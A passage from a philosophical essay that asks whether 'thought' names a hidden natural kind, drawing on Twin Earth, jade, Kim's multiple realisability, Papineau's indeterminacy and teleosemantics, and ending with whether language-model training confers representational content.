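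The weak version of the argument from an unknown essence is less vulnerable to Stich's doubts, because it assumes only that reflection cannot exclude a hidden essence that machines could have. That assumption survives even if it is indeterminate whether "thought" names a hidden kind, since the indeterminacy would depend on facts about people's linguistic judgments, which Stich himself regards as an empirical matter. Lycan makes a related point in a later defence of belief. He thinks that beliefs are inner states, but concedes that behaviourists who denied this were not simply contradicting themselves. If he is right about that, it is hard to settle whether belief is deep or superficial by analysing the word.

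### Could "not a machine" be a limit on thought?

Nick Zangwill objects that philosophers who look to brain science for the nature of mental states assume without argument that mental kinds are natural kinds. Reflection already limits what mental states could be. Nobody needs an experiment to know that mental states are not prime, that the number 2 is not yellow, or that there is nothing it feels like to be a table. Zangwill argues that people must already identify a thing as the right sort of thing to think about it at all. He believes they know in the same way that mental states are too different from physical states to be identical with them or to have a physical essence. He concludes that neuroscience is as irrelevant to the philosophy of mind as history is to whether Julius Caesar is a number.

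He is right that some limits are a priori, and the case for a hidden essence has to allow for them. But his examples differ from the conclusion he wants to draw. The claim that a belief is prime is hard even to understand, while many philosophers and scientists have understood, defended and tried to test the claim that a belief is a brain state. The idea of unconscious thought, which Locke compared with a body without parts, also looked like a mistake about what sort of thing thought could be.

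Even if Zangwill is right about mental and physical states, it doesn't follow that no machine could think. His reason for denying that a thought could be a pattern of electrical switches is equally a reason for denying that it could be a pattern of firing neurons, yet people have brains full of neurons and they think. If a thought can accompany activity in a brain without being that activity, his argument doesn't rule out that a thought could also accompany activity in a machine. Locke's idea that God might add thought to matter allows for this.

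What a thought could *be* is also a different question from what could *have* one. No thought is a machine, but no thought is a person either, though people have thoughts. To rule out thinking machines, we would have to identify something that thought requires and that every machine must lack. Being alive is one candidate, but Putnam could imagine a thinking robot, and the idea did not strike him as nonsense in the way that a prime belief does. Having an immaterial soul is another, but reflection would then have to show that people have souls and that no machine could be given one. Zangwill's examples do not help with either task.

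### What experiments show about kind words

Philosophers on all sides rely on claims about what people would say, and some researchers have asked people. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017), in *Water is and is not H2O*, asked whether a liquid like the one on Twin Earth is water. Putnam simply said no, but participants tended to agree both that there is a sense in which the liquid is water and that, if one thinks about what it really means to be water, there is a sense in which it is not truly water at all.

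The experiments help to separate four theories of how people sort natural kinds:

| What people go by | What they should say about the liquid |
|---|---|
| Surface features only | It is water |
| Deeper causal features only | It is not water |
| Both, in a single judgment | It is water, it is not water, or it is "sort of" water |
| Each separately | It is water in one sense and not in another |

Tobia and colleagues conclude that people use two separate criteria. In a further experiment, contextual cues affected how people classified the liquid. They also extended the findings to a real case, genetically modified organisms, and to graduate students at elite universities, which makes it harder to attribute the result to one odd example or to untrained participants.

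*Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Jussi Haukioja and colleagues, describes three more experiments on natural-kind words. Ordinary speakers again relied on both appearance and underlying nature. But their judgments came in degrees, and they applied a word more readily to a new sample the more closely it resembled familiar ones. A single judgment that weighs both factors explains this at least as well as two separate senses of the word do. Both sets of experiments therefore indicate that appearance matters, but they don't establish how. Philosophers also disagree about whether such judgments are evidence of what words refer to, or only of how people classify things.

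These experiments concern substances and organisms, not "thought" or "belief". If mental words turned out to have two senses, some machine might think in one sense but not in the other. Lycan allows for something like this. Physicists showed that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, so it isn't solid all the way through, but it is still solid in the sense that it is hard and nothing passes through it easily. He says science may one day force people to separate a superficial sense of "believe" from a more demanding one, although he thinks no argument has done so yet. Schwitzgebel suspects that the everyday concept of belief already contains conflicting strands.

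A direct test would be easy to design. Experimenters could describe Schwitzgebel's alien, or a robot with the same dispositions, and ask people whether in one sense it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous but in another sense doesn't really believe this. They could then vary what is inside it while keeping its behaviour and experiences the same. If people's answers stayed the same, "belief" would look more like "extravert", and if they changed, more like "water".

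## Which underlying feature would be the essence, and whether it is discovered or chosen

Suppose that "thought" names an underlying kind. According to premise 2 of the argument from an unknown essence, people can find out which kind it is only by empirical investigation. But human thinkers have many underlying features in common. Their brains use the same chemistry, their neurons interact in similar patterns, they presumably carry out similar computations, and they share an ancestry. Scientists could describe all of this correctly and still not know which of these features makes something a thinker.

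### What pointing leaves open

Philosophers call the general difficulty the *qua problem*, after the Latin for "as". Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, illustrate it with a shoe. If someone holds up a shoe and says only "that", a listener can't tell whether she means this particular shoe, shoes of this type, shoes in general or leather. Pointing at a man adding up a bill and saying that thinking is whatever is going on in him is ambiguous in the same way, because many different things are going on in him.

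Speakers can use a description to narrow down which kind a name refers to. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, gives the example of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, a name that Henry Fairfield Osborn published in 1905 for the species of a fossil animal. The animal also belonged to the kinds dinosaur, animal and big thing, but none of those is a species, so the word "species" settled which kind the name referred to. Nobody introduced "thought" with a similar description. Premise 1 excludes superficial groupings but leaves open what sort of underlying kind to look for.

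There are several sorts of natural kind. In the simplest, all members share a single microstructure. Anything made of atoms with 79 protons, for example, is gold. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many other kinds, including biological species, are *homeostatic property clusters*. Their members share a number of features because some mechanism keeps those features together, but no single feature is required. Tigers tend to have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, partly because they breed with one another and pass on their genes. But a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Finally, Ruth Millikan and others describe *historical kinds*, whose members belong together because of descent or copying. If lions are a historical kind, an animal that evolved separately on another planet would not be a lion, even if nobody could tell it from one.

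Each choice has a different consequence for machines:

| What unites human thinkers | Sort of kind | Which machines could think |
|---|---|---|
| Neural chemistry | Single microstructure | Only those that contain the same chemistry |
| Network dynamics, the physical pattern of activity among neurons | Shared structure at a larger scale | Those whose parts physically interact in the same pattern, which a program that only simulates the pattern might not achieve |
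| Computation | Shared organisation | Any that carry out the right computation |
| Remembering, inferring, planning and so on, with a mechanism that holds them together | Property cluster | Those with enough of the cluster, and perhaps a similar mechanism, with borderline cases |
| Ancestry | Historical kind | None that engineers build from scratch |

If ancestry is what matters, Swampman, an exact copy of a man that forms by accident, couldn't think either. If the kind is a cluster of properties, it is awkward to say it has an essence in the sense of a feature that every member must have. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* treats whether kinds are clusters and whether they have essences as separate questions, so a defender of premise 1 might still say that the mechanism is the essence.

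### Two minerals called jade

So far the clear cases have all been human. But Putnam thought that octopuses feel pain although their brains differ greatly from ours, and functionalists often say the same of imagined Martians and robots. *Multiple realisability* is the claim that one mental state can occur in things that are physically very different. Many philosophers took it to show that mental states are not physical states and that psychology is a science in its own right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Jaegwon Kim used the same claim to argue against that conclusion.

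Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, starts from jade, which is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once took it for one. Normally, each green sample of jade would give people some reason to expect the next one to be green. Kim calls a claim *projectible* if its instances support it in this way. But suppose every sample anybody had examined was jadeite. The samples would all be instances of "jade is green", yet they would be no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" combines a claim about jadeite with a claim about nephrite, and only the first would have been tested.

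Kim adds that if evidence carried over between unrelated kinds, claims would be far too easy to confirm. Someone who had seen many green emeralds could conclude that everything that is an emerald or a flamingo is green, and therefore that flamingos are green. Although "emerald" also covers two groups, African emeralds and the rest, evidence carries over between them because they are alike in the ways that matter.

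Suppose that pain is state N₁ in humans, N₂ in reptiles and N₃ in Martians, and that psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim says they would not be justified in expecting the same of Martians, because the finding depends on how human brains are wired. A functionalist may answer that pain is a more abstract property, that of having *some* state with the right causes and effects. Kim replies that if N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the only such states, then having one of them is just being in N₁ or N₂ or N₃, which is as mixed a property as being jadeite or nephrite. He concludes that there will be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptilian pain but no single theory of pain. If human and machine thought differ in the same way, "thought" does not name a single kind either.

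Kim's argument depends on how deep the differences go. Two computers with different chips can run the same chess program, and if one blunders in a certain position, the other probably will too. Evidence about one is evidence about the other, despite their physical differences, because they share an organisation that explains what they do. People remember the first and last items on a list better than the ones in the middle. It is an empirical question whether many such findings about people also hold for some machine, and for the same reasons. If they did, people and that machine would be more like African and other emeralds than like jadeite and nephrite.

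Kim's conclusion also doesn't exclude machines. Jadeite is still jade, even if jade is not a kind. Putnam accepted this for water. *A Multiple Realization Thesis for Natural Kinds* (Lynch 2012) quotes him as saying that if both H2O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. Putnam still held that XYZ found only on another planet would not be water.

Lynch finds this arbitrary, because it makes the classification of a liquid depend on where it was when people collected their samples. He points out that scientists studying the physical basis of pain must choose their first subjects by behaviour, because they have no physiological theory yet. Suppose they find that all their subjects have a neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, and later meet a creature without one that would have qualified as a subject. Lynch says it would be inconsistent to deny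 that this creature feels pain, because if it had been in the original group, nobody would have concluded that pain requires a neocortex. By the same reasoning, it would be inconsistent to deny that a machine thinks if psychologists would have accepted it as a thinker had it been available when they began.

Putnam could answer that "water" would have had a different meaning if XYZ had been among the samples, so the two verdicts don't conflict. But then whether our word "thought" applies to a machine could depend on what was around when people first used the word, and it would be odd to treat that as a deep fact about machines.

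### Whales and rubies

LaPorte denies that people were mistaken when they called whales fish, though this is a standard example of a popular error that science corrected. On LaPorte's account, earlier speakers used "fish" too vaguely for "whales are not fish" to be either true or false. Biologists later made the sentence true by refining the word. They learned a great deal about whales, including that they are mammals, but no fact about whales required anyone to stop using "fish" for everything that swims in the sea and has fins.

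Jade is his best evidence, because its history resembles Twin Earth. According to a review of the book, Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese speakers who already had a word for nephrite came across jadeite, which was similar but had a different microstructure. Putnam's account implies that they should have refused to call it jade. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they decided to use the word for both. The reviewer says that refusing would have been equally permissible. (Kim's version, in which people discovered that their jade had been two minerals all along, leaves out this decision.)

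Stones with the same microstructure don't always share a name. People used "topaz" only for yellow stones until they found blue ones with much the same composition, which they also called topaz. Rubies and sapphires are both corundum, but they have different names. According to a review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, experts persuaded the public to change how it used "fish" but left its use of "jade" alone. LaPorte seems right that chemistry and biology did not determine these outcomes. But earlier speakers' words may not always have been as vague as he says, since someone who called whales fish might have readily accepted that she was wrong.

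### Doubts about water

Even the standard example, water, involves some choice. The philosopher of chemistry Paul Needham argues that "H2O" is a poor description of what liquid water consists of. Its molecules are constantly breaking into charged fragments and recombining, and joining into clusters and separating again. Many of water's familiar properties depend on this activity, so a collection of separate H2O molecules would not behave like water.

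Michael Weisberg, in "Water is Not H2O" (2006), asks which of several chemical kinds the everyday word "water" picks out. Heavy water, for example, contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with atoms about twice as heavy as usual. Chemists can count it as H2O, but it is about a tenth denser than ordinary water, and a mouse that drank nothing else would die. Before the discovery of deuterium in 1931, speakers had no reason to decide whether such a liquid would be water.

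The historian Hasok Chang, in *Is Water H2O?* (2012), questions how straightforward the discovery that water is H2O was. John Dalton, who introduced modern atomic theory, gave water the formula HO. Chemists knew what weights of hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water, but they needed the relative weights of the atoms to work out the formula, and the formula to work out the relative weights. They disagreed about the formula for roughly half a century.

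Chemists eventually found independent evidence for the formula, so Chang's history doesn't show that it is a convention. Weisberg's point is more damaging to premise 2, because no amount of evidence about heavy water can determine how finely to sort liquids. Chemists could choose whether to count heavy water as water, but the evidence still severely limited their options, since it ruled out classifying water as an element.

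### The islanders and the aeroplane

Speakers may not notice that they are making a choice. In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) develops an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson. On an isolated island, the only things that fly are birds. The islanders call them all "aves", and believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly.

An islander called Edwin sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands and he examines it, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first come across the aeroplane on the ground, he would have said that it was not an ave. On seeing it take off, he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. In either case, he would think that he had made a discovery and that he was using the word as he always had. Nothing in the islanders' earlier use of "ave" favours one outcome over the other.

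"Thinks" could easily work the same way. Until recently, only living people could hold a conversation, so speakers had no need to decide whether thinkers had to be alive. One community might first meet thinking machines by letter. Its members correspond for years with someone who jokes, argues and changes her mind, and they take for granted that she thinks. When they learn that she is a computer, they conclude that some thinkers are not alive. A second community first meets computers as desk calculators and says that these machines calculate without thinking. When later models write letters, its members conclude that one can write a good letter without thinking. Both communities could know all the same facts about the machines, and each would think the other was confused.

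Jackman believes that later usage can settle what people meant all along. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a Kenyan zebra, and soon afterwards they gave another name to a different-looking zebra from what is now Zimbabwe. They later found that the two interbreed and shade into each other. Jackman says that if they had explored the region in between first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to mean the whole species. He thinks it meant only the Kenyan zebra even in 1820, because of what naturalists went on to do. If he is right, what "thought" means today may depend partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. Someone who prefers to say that the meaning changes can still agree that current usage leaves the matter open.

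The comparison assumes that people's beliefs about thinking are as evenly balanced as the islanders' beliefs about aves. Many people would give up the belief that thinkers must be alive more readily than the belief that thinking involves understanding something. If so, usage already favours some outcomes over others.

### Is the concept too vague to decide?

David Papineau argues that our concepts of experience leave such cases open. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he supposes that scientists find a physical state, P, that people are in whenever they report pain and never when they deny it. Anyone in P also has a certain causal organisation, S, which scientists can describe without mentioning carbon or any other material. Human beings always have P and S together, so studying them can't show which is pain.

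Studying something that has S without P would not settle which of them is pain. Papineau imagines a "silicon doppelganger" with our causal organisation but a different chemistry. If someone pricks it with a pin, it says "I am in pain", but it would say so whether or not it was in pain, because S is enough to produce the words. Scientists would already have to know whether pain is S or P to know what its words mean.

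Papineau thinks the concept of pain is too vague to settle whether the doppelganger is in pain, so there is no hidden fact that people can never discover. He compares the concept to an Arctic people's old word for whale oil. When traders bring a petroleum product that looks and works the same, earlier usage need not settle whether the word applies to it. Similarly, people formed the concept of pain from human examples, in which P and S always went together. Papineau says the doppelganger definitely feels however it feels, but it is indefinite whether that counts as "pain", or even as "conscious".

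He expects readers to resist this, and attributes their resistance to a lingering belief that pain is something beyond any physical or structural property. He sees less reason to resist when a concept is defined by typical causes and effects. He says it "looks like a simple question for decision" whether such a concept covers anything with those causes and effects or only things that also share our physical state. If "thought" is a concept of that sort, his view is easier to accept for thought than for pain.

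Brown and Papineau explain why so many concepts might be vague in this way. Scientists have no need to say whether having a nucleus is part of the concept of an atom, because all atoms have nuclei and the word picks out the same things either way. Before modern astronomy, people had no need to say whether a star had to be fixed to a celestial sphere. When it turned out that there were no such spheres, astronomers could have said that there were no stars, but they chose to say that stars were not what people had supposed. Brown and Papineau list "belief" among words that leave similar choices open.

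Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, objects that Papineau shows only that the concept of consciousness *could* be indeterminate. Two properties may apply to exactly the same people without making the concept indeterminate between them. For example, if everyone of above-average height also had thigh bones of above-average length, "tall" would still be about height. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) also finds that Papineau's argument fails. These criticisms do not refute the weaker claim that nothing known about these concepts rules out the indeterminacy.

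### Deciding within limits

Chin proposes that scientists may *stipulate* what "consciousness" refers to, provided that they choose among kinds that research has found. Biologists already do something like this with species. Some group organisms by whether they can interbreed and others by ancestry, and the two methods sometimes divide the same animals differently. Each group picks the kind that suits its research. Chin argues that different groups of consciousness scientists could do the same, and would then classify some borderline creatures, and perhaps some machines, differently.

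The philosopher David Chalmers has objected that either there is something it is like to be a mouse or there isn't, and nobody can define the mouse's experience into or out of existence. This objection is strong for consciousness but weaker for thought, if people can know everything a machine does and how it does it and still disagree about whether to call it thinking. But the choice of a word can have serious consequences. Birch (2022) argues that if one widely held form of materialism is true, it may be indeterminate whether "phenomenal consciousness" refers to a property of mammals' neurons or to a functional property that many more animals have. The moral status of birds, fish and octopuses would then be indeterminate too. Brown and Papineau suggest, in discussing free will, that people can often ask the moral question directly, without first settling what the disputed word means. People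 could likewise ask what they owe to a machine with certain abilities before agreeing on whether it thinks.

If investigation only yields a list of candidates and a decision is needed to choose between them, premise 2 is too strong. A weaker premise, that settling which kind thought is requires investigation, would still support the argument. This change doesn't help the armchair sceptic. Suppose that usage allows people to make "thought" precise either as the computation C, which some machine could carry out, or as the biological process B, which no machine could. On one common treatment of vague words, a sentence is true only if it is true on every permissible way of making its words precise. "No machine could think" is then not true, because it is false if thought is C, so nobody can know it. "Some machine could think" is not true either, because it is false if thought is B.

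To escape this, a sceptic would have to show by reflection that usage doesn't permit C. She could instead stipulate that "thought" means B, but then she would be saying how she intends to use the word.

### Whether the best explanation attracts the word

Many philosophers think that much less is open to choice, because some candidates for what a word refers to are far better than others. David Lewis argued that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural of the properties that fit their use. When people point at copper, they could be picking out copper, or copper together with everything in their kitchens. Copper is the better candidate because, as *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) explains, finding that some samples of copper conduct electricity is evidence that the next sample will. Kim similarly says that chemical kinds matter for minerals because microstructure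 explains so many of their other properties. On this view, the word "thought" refers to whatever best explains the clear cases of thought, even if speakers never chose it.

Brown and Papineau accept that such attraction helps fix reference, but they deny that it is enough without some idea of what sort of thing speakers mean. Neural chemistry explains very well why anaesthetics stop people from thinking, while computation may explain better why people make certain mistakes in arithmetic. Someone therefore has to say which facts about thinking the essence should explain. One candidate might explain far more of these facts than its rivals, and choosing another would then be perverse, but two candidates might also explain them equally well.

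Chin makes a related complaint that Papineau considers only one way of choosing between candidates: finding a case where only one of them is present and asking the subject what it feels. Scientists can also infer that the right candidate is the one that best explains the evidence. This method is more promising for thought than for pain, because planning a journey has results that anyone can check. If a machine without neurons planned journeys well, learned from its failures and was misled by the same things that mislead people, a shared organisation would explain the behaviour of both, while neural chemistry would explain only the human case. That would favour computation for anyone who wants a theory of planning and learning. It would not persuade someone who thinks that only conscious processes count as thought, because she would want to know what the machine feels, and she could not learn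 that from its reports.

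## Evolutionary history as the essence of intentionality

According to *teleosemantics*, a mental state is about something because of what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for doing. Often the relevant history is that of the mechanism that produces or uses the state. This is a theory of intentionality rather than of thought as a whole, but thinking about Paris requires a state that is about Paris. Its defenders compare it with the discovery that water is H2O, so it is a good test of whether people could discover an essence of thought in the same way.

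### The frog and the fly

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. A signal from the optic tectum, a part of its brain, directs the tongue. If the signal were about whatever causes it, the frog could never make a mistake. When the frog snapped at a lead pellet rolled past it, the pellet would have caused the signal, so the signal would be about pellets as well as flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation.

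Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, states the teleosemantic answer for a system with two parts, a producer that generates a state R and a consumer that reacts to R with some behaviour B:

R has the content C if and only if C is the condition under which B fulfils the consumer's biological function.

A trait has the function F if past selection favoured the trait because it caused F. In the frog, the consumer is the system that controls the tongue. Its function is to catch insects, because catching insects helped ancestral frogs survive and breed. Snapping in a certain direction fulfils that function only if there is an insect there. So the signal means roughly "insect over there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. In the same way, a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can no longer pump.

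Teleosemanticists disagree about how evolutionary history determines what a state represents. Millikan thinks the frog's signal means "frog food", because snapping helped frogs only when there was food to catch. Karen Neander argues that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, so on her account a toad that swallows a pellet has perceived it correctly.

Various teleosemanticists accept histories of selection that don't involve genes, including conditioning and other learning, the copying of cultural practices, and the processes by which a growing brain keeps some connections and loses others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the selection must not depend on anyone's intentions, because otherwise the theory would explain intentionality in terms of intentionality.

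### A definition like the chemist's

William Harvey discovered what the heart does more than two centuries before anyone knew about natural selection. Several critics concluded from this that a heart's function can't be what selection favoured it for. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, replied that this objection works only against an analysis of the concept of function, which she was not offering.

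She defines a *proper function*, roughly, in two clauses. An item has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and exists partly because they did F. It can also get F from whatever produced it, if the producer has the function of doing F and normally does F by making such items. The second clause covers screwdrivers, which get their functions from the people who make them.

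Millikan called this a "theoretical definition", the sort a scientist gives in saying that water is HOH or that gold is the element with atomic number 79. People who called a disease "consumption" were similarly talking about several respiratory diseases, chiefly tuberculosis, whether or not they knew it. She thought inventing fictional counterexamples was the wrong way to test such a definition. She allowed that "function" might have turned out to cover two unrelated things, as "jade" does, but claimed that proper functions underlie a surprisingly wide range of cases.

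One can accept the historical theory without accepting Millikan's method. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends the same general account of biological function but argues that Millikan was wrong to defend it by rejecting conceptual analysis. Neander relies on how biologists, who know about natural selection, use the word "function". If she is right, reflection on today's scientific concept of function can reveal that functions depend on history, although reflection on Harvey's concept could not.

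In the lecture *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, Millikan says that a naturalist will regard it as an empirical question which theory of thought content is true. On Millikan's approach, the right history might turn "a barren mental state" into one that means something. Nobody can know her own history by reflection alone, so nobody can know by reflection alone that her own thoughts have content. Millikan thinks that people can still get evidence that they do, by testing their ideas against experience. Searle thought it was plain from his own case that he meant rabbits and not rabbit parts. On Millikan's view he may well have known this, but not a priori.

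### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules there form, by coincidence, an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman behaves just as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so no selection process has favoured any part of him for what it does. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs or desires. Davidson's own theory has the same implication, because it ties thought to a thinker's history, though not to selection.

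Most people feel that Swampman thinks, though everyone can agree that he doesn't remember Davidson's childhood and isn't married to Davidson's wife. Papineau suggests a better example for testing the intuition. If a duplicate of Papineau were standing in the swamp, it would seem odd to deny that it could represent the wetness of the water around it and the attractions of the dry bank.

Millikan replies that an accidental double is like fool's gold, or like the XYZ on Twin Earth. Its "heart" pumps blood, but that is not its function. In the actual world, Millikan says, nothing nearly so intricate exists without the right history, so a thing's present features are an excellent guide to whether it has a purpose. Litmus paper is likewise a good guide to acidity, but turning it red isn't what makes something an acid. Neander adds that people habitually infer functions from the appearance of design,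 and that this habit misleads them in imaginary cases. Fred Dretske, another teleosemanticist, describes a freak storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, with a "fuel gauge" that doesn't move. The gauge isn't broken, though people may want to call it that, because it was never for anything.

If teleosemantics is true, a thinking Swampman is impossible in the way that water without hydrogen is. Like Wakefield's reply to the Chinese room, this comparison stops a contrary intuition from refuting the theory but doesn't support the theory. Swampman also differs from the XYZ on Twin Earth, because a chemist could tell XYZ from water by examining it, but a surgeon would find nothing to distinguish Swampman from Davidson. This objection isn't decisive, since biologists recognise some historical kinds, such as species. But teleosemanticists need a reason to count thoughts as a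 historical kind too.

Consciousness makes the reply harder to accept. Suppose that what a person feels depends only on her present physical state. Swampman would then have a sensation of red if Davidson did. It would presumably seem to him that he was seeing something red, and that looks like a state about something. Dretske denies that Swampman is conscious. Teleosemanticists who disagree have to say either that Swampman has the sensation without its seeming to him that he sees red, or that it does seem so to him but this seeming is not true or false in the usual way.

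### Implants and an oasis

Papineau used to say that a good theory should be allowed to override intuitions about Swampman. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), he explained why he had changed his mind. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, had asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On the usual view, killing people is clearly wrong because they have plans, projects and relationships, and Swamppeople could have none of these without states that represent things.

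David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had made a similar objection in 1997. They agreed that teleosemantics is best understood as a scientific theory like the theory that water is H2O. But chemists did more than find H2O in lakes. The reasoning also relies on what people already meant by "water":

1. Water is whatever liquid plays the "watery role", which includes being clear, tasteless and drinkable.
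2. H2O plays that role.
3. So water is H2O.

Jackson defends conceptual analysis in general because he thinks scientific identifications depend partly on what people already mean by the terms involved. A teleosemanticist who wants to compare belief to a natural kind therefore has to show that states with the right evolutionary history fit what people already mean by "belief". Everyday talk about belief seems to ignore that history. If a woman looks at the sky and takes an umbrella, her friends say she believes it will rain without asking how her ancestors evolved.

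Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagined patients who can no longer form certain beliefs until surgeons give them silicon implants. The patients would care whether the implants let them reason and act as before, but it would be absurd for them to complain that silicon had the wrong evolutionary history. A teleosemanticist could say that the implants inherit a history from the technicians who designed them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore added a case in which the implant forms by accident overnight and a surgeon uses it by mistake, and the patient still has nothing to complain about.

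Papineau answers with the example of a thirsty traveller who finds an oasis full of XYZ. The traveller wouldn't turn it down for not being H2O, but this doesn't show that chemists are wrong about water. People care about the role water plays, and the scientific claim is about what plays that role in the actual world. Teleosemantics, as he then understood it, claims only that states with a history of selection play the role of beliefs in the actual world, so it can leave open whether "belief" is a rigid designator. If the word applies to the role itself, or to whatever plays the role in each possible world, then imaginary Swamppeople have beliefs.

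This saves the Swamppeople from being eaten, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in 2002 that such a theory hardly differs from functionalism, which also starts with a causal role and asks what plays it. Peter Schulte later added that playing a role in the actual world is not enough to make something an essence. Water covers 71% of the Earth, but that is not what makes it water. Being H2O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas a mental state's present powers seem to depend on its present structure rather than its history, since Swampman's states have the same powers without the history.

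### Why the features go together

In his 2022 reply to Schulte, Papineau drops the neutral attitude to Swampman. He now holds that the essence of a kind is the property that explains why its features occur together. Swallows, bats and dragonflies, for example, all catch insects in flight, and they share sharp senses, an ability to swoop and a large mouth or beak. Each group evolved these features separately, through selection for catching flying insects, and Papineau takes this selection to be the essence of the kind "aerial insectivore".

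He argues that systems that represent things form a kind of the same sort. They typically have many states for different circumstances, recognise one thing under varied conditions, build complex representations from simpler ones and improve through learning. A monkey, for instance, can recognise a leopard from different angles and in poor light. Sophisticated eyes alone have evolved dozens of times. These features keep appearing together because selection favours animals that fit their behaviour to their circumstances. He concludes that this selection is the essence of representation, that "belief" names a kind with this essence, and that Swampman therefore has no beliefs.

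This is a better answer than the earlier one, because it gives history something to explain. But what causes a pattern need not be what makes each thing part of it. If a bird formed by accident in a swamp and lived on midges, few people would deny that it was an aerial insectivore. Papineau does, but anyone who doubts his verdict on Swampman will doubt this one too. Rival theories also explain present behaviour without mentioning selection. One is *success semantics*, on which a belief is true in the circumstances where acting on it would satisfy the believer's desires. Papineau accepts that such work can be "perfectly productive".

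Papineau's own doubts about whether "pain" picks out a physical state or a causal organisation add to the difficulty. Until recently, everything with the organisation of a believer also had a history of natural selection. So it might be just as open whether "belief" picks out the organisation or the history, unless the explanation of why these features cluster settles which it is.

### Does training count as selection?

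A teleosemanticist can dismiss Swampman because he doesn't exist. But Papineau is clear that actual cases are different, because if there were many real Swamppeople who acted as believers do, a history of selection would not be what plays the role of belief in the actual world. Neural networks are real and numerous. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory grounding content solely in evolutionary history will struggle to account for what language models can do.

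Given the argument in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a teleosemanticist must either deny that these models represent anything or count their training as the right sort of history.

Goldstein and Levinstein take the second way in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Language models learn by predicting the next word. After each batch of predictions, a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, to reduce that error. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it did to reduce error in training, just as the function of a trait is whatever it did to help ancestors survive. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, while training pushes the weights in a helpful direction. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes provide a goal and a difference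 between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Training also differs from evolution in that it usually alters one network instead of selecting from a population. But learning also alters one brain, and many teleosemanticists already accept learning as a source of functions. Human intentions are a more serious complication. The adjustments are mechanical, but engineers choose the goal, and people often rate a model's answers in later training. If a model's states got their functions only from what those people wanted, the states' content would derive from human intentions, as a road sign's meaning does.

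It is also unclear what training selects *for*. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes two stages. Pre-training rewards probable continuations of a text, even if they are false. Later fine-tuning does select against answers for being false or incoherent. A teleosemanticist might therefore say that pre-training produces states that are only about words, and that fine-tuning is needed for states about the world.

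That conclusion does not follow, because a part can have a more specific function than the whole. Evolution favours whatever helps animals reproduce, yet the frog's signal is about insects, not reproduction. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program could use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. If training kept these states because tracking the board improved the predictions, Papineau's formula suggests that they are about the board. One could still say they are only about patterns in lists of moves. Philosophers disagree in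 a similar way over whether the frog's signal is about food or small dark things.

The formula also needs a consumer, something in the system that uses the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state means within a system that already uses its states in an organised way, but doesn't explain how that organisation arises. In the Othello model, the later stages of processing are a plausible consumer, since changing the earlier states changes what they do. In other networks, researchers would have to find out whether anything uses the state, and being able to read information from it with a program doesn't show that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence on those inconclusive.

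Taken literally, Papineau's statement of the essence of intentionality would exclude language models, because it mentions natural selection and animals. But he also allows functions that come from learning. Studying frogs and monkeys can't settle whether natural selection is required or learning is enough, because all their learning depends on brains that natural selection shaped. Someone who concluded from teleosemantics that no machine could think would have to argue that natural selection is required, and they can't establish that by analysing the concept of thought.

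On the broad version, a machine's history could matter more than anything inside it. Suppose a computer filled a network with random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. The two networks would give the same answers, but only the trained one's states would be about anything. To tell which network had thoughts, we would have to find out where each one's weights came from. The online post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* mostly accepts that Swampman's states would not be about anything either, arguing that his existence would take a "thermodynamic miracle" and so matters little for AI safety.

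## How science would look for the essence, and what it would say of machines

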